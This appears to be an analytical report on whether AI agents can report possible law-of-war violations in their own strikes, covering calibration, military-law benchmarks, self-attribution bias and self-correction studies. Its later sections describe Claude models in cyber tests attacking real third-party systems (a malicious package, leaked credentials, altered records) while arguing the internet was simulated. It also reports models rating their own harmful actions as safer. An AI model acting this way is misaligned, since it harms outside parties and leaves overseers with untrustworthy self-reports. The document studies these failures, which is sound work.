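OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was very well calibrated on exam questions after its initial training, with an expected calibration error of 0.007, but that the further training to make it a usable assistant raised the error to 0.074. Newer models may do better or worse, but an error of seven percentage points would make a 2% threshold unreliable.

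*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that common training and testing methods reward a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty. The same incentive could do more damage with rare events. If 98% of the strikes in a training set are lawful and the model earns a point for each correct verdict, it can score 98% by always answering "lawful". This scoring doesn't reward the model for distinguishing a 1% risk from a 10% risk. Exam questions are also a weak guide to rare events. Models get a fair share of them wrong, but the reporting threshold depends on how a model behaves when it assigns a violation a very low probability.

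Testing this directly takes many cases. To be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than 2% of the strikes an agent considers safe, reviewers would have to investigate about 150 of those strikes, chosen at random, and find no violation. To show that the rate is below 1%, they would need about 300. The sample must include strikes that nobody complained about. In the example above, the agent cleared 883 strikes, one of which was a violation. A random audit of 100 of them would have about an 11% chance of including that strike.

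Simulated strikes can supply more cases, since their designers know which ones contain a violation. But the designers choose how obvious the clues are, and a model calibrated on clear scenarios may not be calibrated on a jammed video feed. Even an agent that accurately estimates how likely other forces' strikes are to be violations may give lower estimates for its own strikes because they are its own, so testers should measure its accuracy on its own strikes separately.

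### Words in place of numbers

Most reporting rules set their thresholds in words, and people attach very different probabilities to those words. Central Command and the inspector general disagreed about whether the same complaint was "credible," mainly because one required confirmation and the other required a reason to look further. An agent that has read thousands of legal and military texts has encountered both uses of "credible," along with the one in the 2026 press memorandum.

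US intelligence agencies have a standard scale on which "very unlikely" means a 5% to 20% chance and "almost no chance" means 1% to 5%. An analyst could therefore correctly describe a 4% risk as "almost no chance", although it is twice the 2% threshold. If an agent describes a 4% risk that it hit a clinic this way, most commanders will take that as a reason to move on, although the rule would require them to order a review.

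The style of an explanation also affects how much people trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its standard explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without making the answers more accurate, while wording that matched the model's own uncertainty brought their confidence closer to the answers' actual accuracy. A long, fluent account of why a strike was lawful could therefore reassure a commander more than the evidence justifies.

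Testers can find out what an agent means by "credible" by showing it a series of incidents with steadily stronger evidence. In one session they ask for the probability of a violation, and in another they ask whether the information is credible. They then note the probability at which the agent's answer to the second question changes. If the agent first calls information credible at 40%, it is applying something like Central Command's old reading, even if it can recite a different definition. The testers can then repeat the series with the 2020 definition written out in full, and with the source changed from an American pilot to a local doctor who has the same access to the facts.

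The simplest protection is to have the agent record its estimate of the risk of a violation for every strike, and have a separate program compare that estimate with a threshold that a commander set in advance. The agent then can't decide that a 4% risk is not "credible". It could still lower its estimate, so the program should keep every estimate for a strike, not only the last.

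## How well language models judge strikes that are not their own

An agent that can't recognize a violation in someone else's strike is unlikely to recognize one in its own, which it may also judge more leniently. Researchers have tested language models on the law of war with quizzes, planning exercises and simulated campaigns. The models' scores depend heavily on how much information they get at the start of a test.

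### What models choose in a simulated war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* reports on 90 simulated air conflicts. In each, a single model played all six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of those actions were strikes, with five each on military targets, dual-use sites such as bridges and ports, and civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. The average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation was 3.47 for LLaMA-3.1, 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth.

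To measure how much harm the models tolerated, the study gave each dual-use and civilian target a casualty value averaged from three real attacks, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The models' strikes on these targets had an average value of 16.5 in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five, so a short test may not show how a model behaves late in a long operation.

These models are now old, and each played only 30 simulations. LLaMA-3.1 was reliably more likely than either of the others to strike at least one civilian target, but its average number of civilian strikes was statistically different only from Gemini 2.5's. Half the actions on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged attacks, and no human players took the same test for comparison.

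The study also measures what models choose, not whether they can label a violation. The menu explicitly labeled the refugee camp, so the models didn't have to identify it, and nobody asked them whether a strike was lawful. A model could choose to strike the camp and still call the strike unlawful when asked.

### Knowing the rule

Models do best when they only have to recall a rule. *ARMOR 2025* tested them on 519 multiple-choice questions, which language models wrote from passages of US military rules and people checked against the source passages. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 both scored 95.4%. Even Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 81.1%, where random guessing among three options would score about 33%. The models did worse on questions that required them to weigh competing values or resolve ambiguity than on questions about facts stated in the scenario.

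Models also usually refuse requests that openly ask for help breaking the law. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, wrote 322 prompts that asked eight models to help violate the 161 rules of customary law identified by the ICRC. According to a summary in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98%. But the requests were easy to recognize as unlawful, and Mavi and colleagues found that models were still vulnerable to prompts that used technical language or asked for code, both of which are common in a military agent's ordinary work. Refusing also takes less understanding than classifying, because a model can turn down a request to bomb civilians without knowing which rule the attack would break.

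### Noticing the fact that matters

To apply the rule on hospitals, a model must know the rule and also notice that a hospital is present. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and asked each model to plan an operation. Experts in military law wrote checklists of the legal constraints, and three language models used these to score the plans. One score measured how many of the applicable constraints a model mentioned, and another measured how often its plan complied with them.

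Claude Opus 4.6 did best, mentioning 90.4% of the constraints and complying with 92.0%. Three small models, of the kind a military might run on a laptop when the enemy jams its communications, mentioned 25% to 30% and complied with 31% to 39%. Compressing the small models to run faster made them worse, with Llama 3.2-3B's compliance falling from 31.0% to 7.5%.

Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because the model failed to recognize a constraint, not because it recognized one and ignored it. The correlation between the two scores is weak evidence for this, since more capable models would probably do better on both anyway. The plans are better evidence, because small models often authorized strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. When five of the models reasoned step by step before answering, their compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage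 points, partly because they wrote out checks such as whether the target was a protected site.

The scenarios make possible violations easier to notice than they would be in the field. In the sample prompt that Li and colleagues print, enemy fighters hold a building 30 meters from a maternity hospital. The prompt includes the number of people sheltering there, a warning that the building could collapse onto the hospital's roof, and an instruction to address proportionality. Because the prompt directs the model to the hospital, mentioning it in the answer doesn't show that the model would notice such a risk unprompted.

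It is hard to say how much such prompting helps, but a test in a related area suggests that it matters. The test looked at how well models follow international norms on protecting women in conflict and including them in peacemaking. Models did worse when the prompt didn't name the norms, according to *Women Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI*, a Tech Policy Press commentary by the people who built the test.

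For comparison, *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) piloted HumRightsBench, a test of human rights law, with scenarios about the right to water. In one, a poor settlement depends on a few public taps that are often dry. The models had to identify the kind of failure, pick the legal rule that applied, rank several rules by authority and relevance, and propose remedies. On a scale where 1 means every answer was correct, Gemini 3 scored 0.577 overall, GPT-5 0.537, Claude Opus 4.7 0.508 and the much smaller Qwen 3.5-9B 0.339.

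The three large models scored 0.72 to 0.77 on picking the rule, but 0.47 to 0.71 on the two questions about the kind of failure. That fits the idea that noticing a violation is harder than knowing the law. But some of the gap may come from the questions, because the human rights experts who reviewed them pointed out that several kinds of failure could fit the same facts.

The large models scored lowest, 0.18 to 0.24, on ranking the rules. Thais and colleagues graded this task strictly. A model ranking five rules failed if it put more than one pair in the wrong order. They also say the task goes only slightly beyond recall. For the remedies, two human raters agreed on which answers were good enough barely more often than chance would predict. The overall scores are therefore a poor basis for saying that models get human rights law wrong half the time.

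### Judging a finished plan

Li and colleagues also ran a small experiment that comes closer to labeling someone else's strike. Five models judged whether each of 27 finished plans violated the law. They agreed with human experts 71.1% of the time on average when they used their own legal judgment, and 88.9% of the time when they used the experts' checklists.

The published percentages fit only one split of the plans, 13 lawful and 14 unlawful, so readers can calculate how many errors of each kind the models made.

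| Model | Violations missed, own judgment (of 14) | Lawful plans flagged, own judgment (of 13) | Violations missed, checklist (of 14) | Lawful plans flagged, checklist (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, missed 4 of the 14 violations when it used its own judgment. In the earlier example of 1,000 strikes, the agent missed one of the 20 violations and flagged 98 lawful strikes. At Opus 4.6's error rates, it would miss about six violations and flag about 150 lawful strikes. With only 14 violations in the test, though, the model's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%. Some of the errors may also be disagreements, because disproportionate force was the most common violation in the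 main test and human experts often disagree about proportionality.

The checklists cut the number of missed violations by at least half for every model, which is encouraging because a checklist takes almost no effort to use. But a checklist also specifies what a model should look for. Experts can write general questions in advance, such as whether the impact point lies inside a listed site, but they can't anticipate every fact that will matter in a particular strike.

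A model's verdict can also depend on whose forces carried out the attack. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, gave seven models pairs of descriptions of war crimes and other violations, identical except that the two countries were swapped. The models classified each act, rated its severity from 1 to 10, and argued for each side. Another model scored how much the paired answers differed, from 0 to 15. All seven models were less consistent about countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, than about fictional countries or real ones without recent conflicts, with average scores 0.50 to 2.11 points higher.

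Some of the inconsistency was unrelated to nationality, since rewording a prompt's opening sentence also changed the answers. The scores also measure only whether a model treated two countries differently, not which answer was right. More important for reporting, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the pairs about countries in conflict or tension, for example by calling the described events factually wrong. A model that did this with a real allegation could dismiss it before considering whether it was credible. Testers should therefore swap the names of the forces in every case they use.

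Li and colleagues found that the three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any of the equally violent scenarios set in post-Soviet Eurasia. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of all scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%, yet Claude's plans complied with the law more often than GPT-5.4 Pro's. An agent that refuses to assess a strike may leave a violation unreported, even though a refusal may be harmless in a chatbot.

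### Facts on paper and facts in the field

Based on these scores, I think the best models have nearly solved one part of the problem, knowing the rules, and they may soon nearly solve another, judging a complete file. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 94.5% of the constraints when it reasoned first, and developers have released stronger models since. Written tests can even underestimate an agent, because a model answering a quiz can't query a no-strike list or request another image.

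The tests provide much less evidence about whether an agent would assemble a complete file. In version B of the invented strike, the agent didn't open the update about the clinic. A written scenario based on that case would probably begin with the fact that the ground floor holds a clinic on the no-strike list, so the model wouldn't need to open the update to learn this. A scenario based on Kunduz would likewise include the fact that the building was a hospital, which the gunship's crew didn't know.

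Shoker and Dorsey (2026) broaden this objection in *Testing the Limits*. They argue that static tests reveal little about how a model behaves in a hierarchical organization under time pressure, and that evaluators should test the whole system, including the data, interface, people and pace of work. In its war with Iran, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that pace, a model might correctly flag a target as doubtful but have no effect, because nobody has time to read its explanation.

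Models may also fail to express doubt when they should. When Li and colleagues deleted 40% of the sentences in their scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6's score for the tactical quality of its plans fell from 0.84 to 0.74. With 60% deleted, it fell to 0.52. Replacing 40% of the tactical details with contradictory ones lowered the score more than either deletion, to 0.48.

These scores measure tactics, not legality, so they don't show how many violations a model would miss, but the way the plans failed is still worrying. Beyond 40% deletion, the models did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. If the details about terrain and nearby civilians were gone but the troop numbers remained, they often planned from the troop numbers alone. When reports conflicted, they tended to follow one and ignore the other. An agent that reviewed a strike this way could conclude that no civilians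 were present because the file had no information about them, even if its probabilities were well calibrated on complete files.

Testers could check for this directly by removing the clinic from the file but leaving a trace of it, such as a gap in the numbering of the no-strike updates, and seeing whether the model requests the missing update.

### The missing test

None of these researchers asked a model to decide whether an incident was reportable, and no other public test of that decision has turned up. *ARMOR 2025* has a category called "False Reporting and Accurate Reporting", but the sample question printed for it asks how an ethics official should respond to a request for the status of a senior officer's financial disclosure.

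Deciding whether to report a strike should in some ways be easier than the judgments researchers have tested, because it requires only a suspicion worth reviewing. Researchers could test this with the 27 plans from *WARBENCH* by presenting each one as an attack that had taken place and asking models whether it warranted further review.

A realistic test would be harder to build, because nobody would hand an agent on duty a single suspicious case and ask for a verdict. The test would have to scatter a few reportable incidents among hundreds of routine log entries, give the agent another job, and record whether it raised the incidents without being asked.

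## Why models judge their own actions more leniently

The tests on the law of war asked models about plans that someone gave them. An agent reviewing its own strike also has its earlier reasoning and its decision to fire in its context. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that this can make a model rate an action as safer or more correct than it would rate the same action without that context. They call this tendency self-attribution bias.

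### The same action in three places

In a conversation with a language model, hidden markers separate the user's turns from the model's. Khullar and colleagues used this separation to change who appeared to have acted while keeping the action the same. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the same-turn version, the model acted and rated the action in a single response. In the previous-turn version, the action appeared in one of the model's earlier turns, and the user then asked for a rating.

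The researchers tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In one task, a model wrote a patch (a proposed change to a program) for a real software bug and then scored how correct the patch was. Automated tests showed which patches worked. In another task, the researchers planted comments in the code that appeared to come from its maintainers and encouraged insecure programming. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the bad advice, and asked it how risky each one was and whether to approve it. Two other tasks simulated computer use. One had 200 scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails. In the other, a model facing replacement could email confidential documents to outsiders.

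Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the scores separated working patches from broken ones. The AUROC is the probability that the model scored a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

When GPT-5 rated its own code patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in a later turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 in the turn that produced them. This means that out of every 100 pairs of one working and one broken patch, it misordered about 1 in the fresh conversation, 8 in the later turn, and 11 in the same turn. Raising every score equally would not have changed the AUROC, but the scores of broken patches rose more than those of working ones. The model was therefore most lenient toward broken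 patches, where leniency does the most damage. However, 0.99 is a very high baseline for judging code, and the size of the drop may differ on messier tasks.

The same leniency affected decisions. In one setting, it made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the planted advice. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had leaked the document itself. Such reversals were uncommon, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, reports a smaller average effect for phishing. After the researchers forced models to click a malicious link, the models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

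Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated insecure code. The bias did not steadily shrink or grow with more reasoning.

A lower rating is sometimes justified for a strike, because the agent's own conversation can contain good reasons for the action that an outsider lacks. This doesn't explain the coding result, where automated tests showed that the model's scores had become less accurate. No such tests existed for the email leaks, but it is hard to think of a reason that would justify lowering a rating from 10 to 0.

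### Saying "you did this" has little effect

The most important experiment for an agent that has to report on itself tested whether a model's risk scores depend on who it is told wrote the code. Khullar and colleagues kept insecure patches in the user's turn and varied only the stated author, which was the model itself, another model, or no one. Across these three versions, a given model's average scores typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Scores fell much further when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn, with no statement about its author.

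The leniency also depended on which model had actually produced the code, and most of it disappeared when the researchers inserted one model's code into another model's turn. Claude Sonnet 4 kept an AUROC of 0.99 on GPT-5's patches in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. The follow-up question therefore does not explain the leniency by itself, since it would also have raised the scores of other models' code.

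A developer could easily miss this leniency when testing a military agent. Suppose the developer collects files on a hundred past strikes by human crews, writes "you carried out this strike" at the top of each, and measures how many violations the agent recognizes. Despite the label, the agent would be judging other people's actions, so its score would probably be too high. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 4 of 14 violations in the finished plans from the previous experiments, and for the same reason it could well miss a larger share in strikes it has just carried out. For a valid test, the developer has to let the agent act in a simulation first, then ask it about that action in the same conversation.

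The pattern has exceptions. In the phishing scenarios, models were more lenient when an action appeared as their own, even though the researchers had written it in advance. Seven of the ten models were harsher on essays they had not written when those essays were presented as theirs. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found a case where wording does matter. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, about the latitudes of cities and then let it answer again, usually after advice from a fictitious second model. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence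 by about 21 percentage points. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model. Both results can be true, because telling a model that an answer is someone else's may remove its attachment to that answer, even if telling it that an unfamiliar patch is its own doesn't create an attachment.

Gemma also overweighted contrary advice by about a factor of two, even when it was shown its first answer. If larger agents do the same, an outside message that contradicts the agent's account, like the calls from hospital staff during the Kunduz attack, might overcome much of the leniency.

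Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, gave six models 200 records of failures with deliberately ambiguous causes. Each model judged every record twice, once in the role of the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor, with only the role in the prompt changed. In 22 of the 100 failures that involved a human user, GPT-5 blamed circumstances as the agent but blamed the agent's own work as the auditor. It did the opposite in one case. The newer GPT-5.1 showed the self-serving pattern in only 5 of the same 100 failures, but in 23 of the 100 failures between two agents.

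A model's role may change how it assigns blame for an ambiguous failure more easily than how it rates the risk of plainly insecure code, which could explain why the role mattered here. When nine people die after a forecast of two deaths, the cause could be bad luck or a careless estimate, and blaming bad luck makes a report seem less necessary.

### Errors that models correct only for others

Models can be lenient when correcting their own work, as well as when rating it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The simplest error was a statement that 1 + 1 is 3. Models that readily corrected the user often left the same error uncorrected in their own answer.

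Tsui's "blind spot" measures the percentage drop in how often a model corrects an error when the error is in its own answer instead of the user's message. If a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is the user's, but in only 28 when the same error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average across 14 open models not specifically trained in step-by-step reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

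Tsui planted these errors, so the percentages do not estimate how often models miss their own errors in normal use. Tsui also took errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They therefore had the knowledge to catch at least that share, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

Tsui's reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that extra reasoning didn't help. But Tsui's models were still working on an answer and could go back and improve it, while Khullar and colleagues' models were rating something they had already finished. Khullar and colleagues' less encouraging result is probably the better guide to strikes, since no later step can undo a strike.

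An independent study, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), reports that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user, across three benchmarks and three ways of measuring confidence. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining. The study finds the same effect of position as the coding and email experiments, but it used different models and tasks, so it is not a replication of them.

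Some apparent leniency toward oneself is explained by an agent's distance from the fault. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested whether agents in a chain of companies could identify where a fault had started. In one set-up, GPT agents were right 13.4% of the time when the fault began in their own company and 44.3% when it began in another. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for each agent's distance from the fault, and accuracy varied enormously by position even when there was only one company. This problem is less of a risk for Khullar and colleagues because they compared ratings of the same action, but any study that compares an agent's own faults with different faults by others needs a similar control.

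### Possible causes

Nobody has yet identified the mechanism. One possible explanation is that models recognize their own text without being told it is theirs. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its prediction on a few possible next words. Models trained as assistants had lower entropy when reading their own text than when reading another model's, and the gap was largest when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. A base model, which lacked that training, showed no such gap.

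When Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B directly whether someone had planted the start of its answer, it could often tell, but it used a different internal mechanism. This fits the finding that a model's own history affects its ratings when a statement of authorship does not. The researchers did not test whether this recognition causes lenient ratings, and they used older models and simple prompts.

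Models' recognition of their own output is also unreliable. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that it often depends on surface cues such as formatting, and that some models are more likely to claim successful coding runs as their own than failed ones.

Training data may explain the failure to correct errors. Tsui found that the typical example in several common training sets contains no phrase such as "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples rich in corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot across the models by 89.3%. Nobody has shown that this explanation extends to lenient ratings, but if it does, developers could train much of the bias away.

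A model's stated confidence may also partly reflect commitment. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that it expresses readiness to commit to an answer, while the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers follow the evidence more closely. An agent that has fired is fully committed, so its stated confidence that the strike was lawful may be especially uninformative.

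None of these explanations requires an intention to deceive. Khullar and colleagues point out that models with no plan to protect one another can still produce results that look like collusion, because each one approves actions it recognizes as its own. A commander who receives no report can't tell from that alone whether the models colluded.

### What the experiments leave out

Khullar and colleagues describe their tasks and prompts as simple. They did not study long operations with many turns or transcripts that software had summarized, and they had few cases in which a model did something seriously harmful without being pushed into it. In the computer-use tasks, they left out cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action. A reader of the online summary of *Self-Attribution Bias* asked how much of the effect comes from the action appearing twice in the context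 and how much from the process that led to the action. The question remains open, though an agent reviewing its own strike would normally have the whole process in its context.

None of the experiments involved weapons or the law of war. The bias could be weaker in that setting, since developers train models to treat killing as serious, and some models in the essay experiments were harsher on what appeared to be their own work. It could also be stronger, because an agent in a long operation has many more of its own statements to agree with.

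Evidence from longer tasks is hard to interpret. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed they were not, and suggests that the agents had never checked. An agent that doesn't look at the damage will also fail to report a violation, but judging its actions more strictly would not fix that.

### From a 10% risk to silence

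A modest bias can matter a great deal when the threshold for reporting is low. Suppose the evidence from a strike supports a 10% probability of a violation, and the agent must report anything above the illustrative 2% threshold. The odds of a violation are 1 to 9. Statisticians often work with the natural logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up:

ln(0.10 ÷ 0.90) ≈ −2.2

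Now suppose that leniency toward its own action lowers the agent's log-odds by 2. **This shift is illustrative.** Khullar and colleagues measured ratings on a ten-point scale, not probabilities, and nobody has measured the shift for strikes. The agent arrives at −4.2, which converts back to

1 ÷ (1 + e^4.2) ≈ 1.5%

The agent stays silent. A shift of 2 divides the odds of a violation by about 7.4. Evidence 7.4 times as likely after a lawful strike as after a violation would have the same effect, but the agent received none.

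With the same shift, the agent would not report a strike whose real probability of being a violation is between 2% and about 13%. In version A of the invented strike, the unexpected death toll alone supported a probability of about 17%. The shift would lower that estimate to 2.7%, so the agent would still report the strike, but with a shift slightly above 2.3 it would not. For a blatant violation, the estimate would fall only from 90% to about 55%. Such an agent would pass a test made up of obvious atrocities but fail on doubtful cases, where a commander most needs the report.

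The fall in AUROC suggests that the shift would vary from strike to strike. If it were the same for every strike, the commander could correct it by lowering the threshold to about 0.28%. But when an agent is more lenient toward its bad actions than its good ones, it ranks some violations below lawful strikes, and a threshold low enough to catch those violations also flags many lawful strikes. To set even that threshold, the commander would need the agent's estimates for many of its own past strikes and the results of investigations into them.

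## How an agent can argue away the signs of a violation

That calculation assumed that the agent read the evidence from its strike correctly but judged it too leniently. An agent can also err earlier, while interpreting the evidence. It might notice a sign that the target may be protected, find a reason to dismiss it, and carry on. When it later decides whether there is anything to report, it relies on a record that already includes its reason for dismissing the sign.

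Suppose an agent is assigned to destroy a workshop and has settled on a building. In the morning its camera shows women and children lining up at the door. The agent concludes that they are workers' families collecting wages, which is possible and lets the task continue. An hour later a van unloads small white boxes, and the agent logs a delivery of drone parts. Already committed to the task, it chose a convenient explanation for the line and then used it to interpret the boxes. If it calls the strike lawful because of these interpretations, it has made a motivated misclassification, even if its log contradicts nothing it wrote.

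### Four break-ins during tests

The best-documented examples come from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of data in an invented scenario. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

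Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting the invented company to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new packages, and the model used one firm's leaked credentials to enter its database. An unreleased research model lost contact with its assigned target, went looking for it, and broke into an unrelated company's system. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the invented one. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the test, and downloaded and altered user records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to quit didn't work, and the model attacked a third party.

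Mythos 5's run follows the four steps closely. It committed early to publishing the package. Soon afterward, the registry's bot protection led it to write that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it noted that publishing to the real registry would be a real and unacceptable attack, then concluded, fairly confidently, that the internet was simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives two reasons for this conclusion. The model did not recognize the authorities behind the websites' security certificates, and the systems showed a date in 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. When real scanners later installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

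### A first account that relied on the agents' words

In that first account, from July, Anthropic called the three incidents it then knew of "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. On this view, the models acted on a false but arguably reasonable belief. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped its attack once it recognized that the target was a real company.

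By September, Anthropic had changed its view and found biased reasoning, along with recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The research model's behavior also looked less reassuring. When researchers replayed its run from the point where it had recognized the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

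The July account largely adopted the agents' explanation, even though it was written with the full transcripts available. It was written quickly so that the incidents could be disclosed soon. An officer who has to decide within a day whether to report a strike is also short of time, and might have only the agent's summary.

### The same evidence, read twice

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have read the evidence correctly by showing separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident. The copies saw one output at a time, without the history, and judged whether it came from a real or a simulated system. They attributed 79% of the outputs to real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in 1% of actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the question in 27%.

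The research model showed a smaller gap. It spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) testing whether the internet it had reached was real. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be signs of a real system. The model itself judged only 31% to be signs of a real system, 38% to be signs of a simulation, and 24% to be ambiguous. Some of the evidence did point toward a simulation, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. But the original mistake was not a fluke, because the model concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of replays of this period.

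These comparisons are not perfectly even, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked the working agents. Anthropic also used language models to grade much of the reasoning, and it trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage. The two gaps can't be compared directly, because the research model's figures cover only the period when it was actively debating the question.

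Part of the gap may also be justified. The agents had been told explicitly that they had no internet access, and designers of such exercises often add realistic detail, as Anthropic pointed out in July. An agent that starts out 99% sure it is in a simulation shouldn't abandon that belief after seeing one realistic web page.

But weak signs add up. Suppose each output is three times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. A single output raises the probability of a real system from 1% to about 3%. Five independent outputs multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243:

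(1 ÷ 99) × 243 ≈ 2.5

Odds of 2.5 to 1 are a probability of about 71%. An agent that compares each sign with its original 99% and discards it as too weak will stay at 1% no matter how many signs arrive. Real signs are rarely independent, since a good simulation would fake many of them at once, so the odds should still grow, but more slowly than in this example.

Mythos 5 also reinterpreted evidence that should have counted against its explanation. After finding many real websites, it wrote that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". An agent that treats realistic details only as signs of a good simulation can find almost no evidence that it isn't in one.

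### How the reading changed over the run

Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The next table gives the approximate share of answers that acknowledged this possibility.

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after committing to the package (about action 70) | 88% at the peak |
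| Up to about action 170 | around 60% |
| About action 250 | 15% |
| From there to the first summary (about action 870) | 5% to 25% |
| Between the two summaries, including publication of the package (about action 1,400) | near zero |
| After the second summary (about action 1,690) | 40%, then around 30% |

The model acknowledged the risk most often just after choosing its plan. It did so less as it gathered more evidence that the internet was real, and almost never by the time it published the package. If a strike agent behaves the same way, the best time to ask it about risk is when it selects a target, and the worst is after hours of preparation.

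The summaries in the table replaced older parts of the transcript. Acknowledgment fell to almost zero after the first summary and rose sharply after the second. Nobody has shown why. A summary might lower acknowledgment by keeping an excuse while dropping the evidence against it, or raise acknowledgment by dropping the excuse.

When the model gave a small probability of harm in some answers, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew this estimate and insisted that its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2% at most.

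With a reporting threshold of 2%, the first answer would trigger a report and the second probably wouldn't, although the evidence was the same. If an agent expresses doubt and a commander responds by asking it to justify the strike, the commander may therefore get a lower estimate and no new information. Asking the agent what it could check would probably be more useful.

In five places, Mythos 5's reasoning responded to signs of a real system by noting that the next step would work either way, without addressing whether the system was real. It wasn't considering a harmful action in any of these cases, so they are weak evidence that it didn't care about harm. They do show how an agent can consider whether a step will work instead of whose system it is.

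### A reminder that wears off

Anthropic suspected that the agent continued partly because it was already continuing. To test this, researchers replayed the run from points near harmful actions and inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing in its context. It stopped 55% of the time when one of its own turns followed the message, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Without the message, it never stopped. The same pattern appeared in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the research model.

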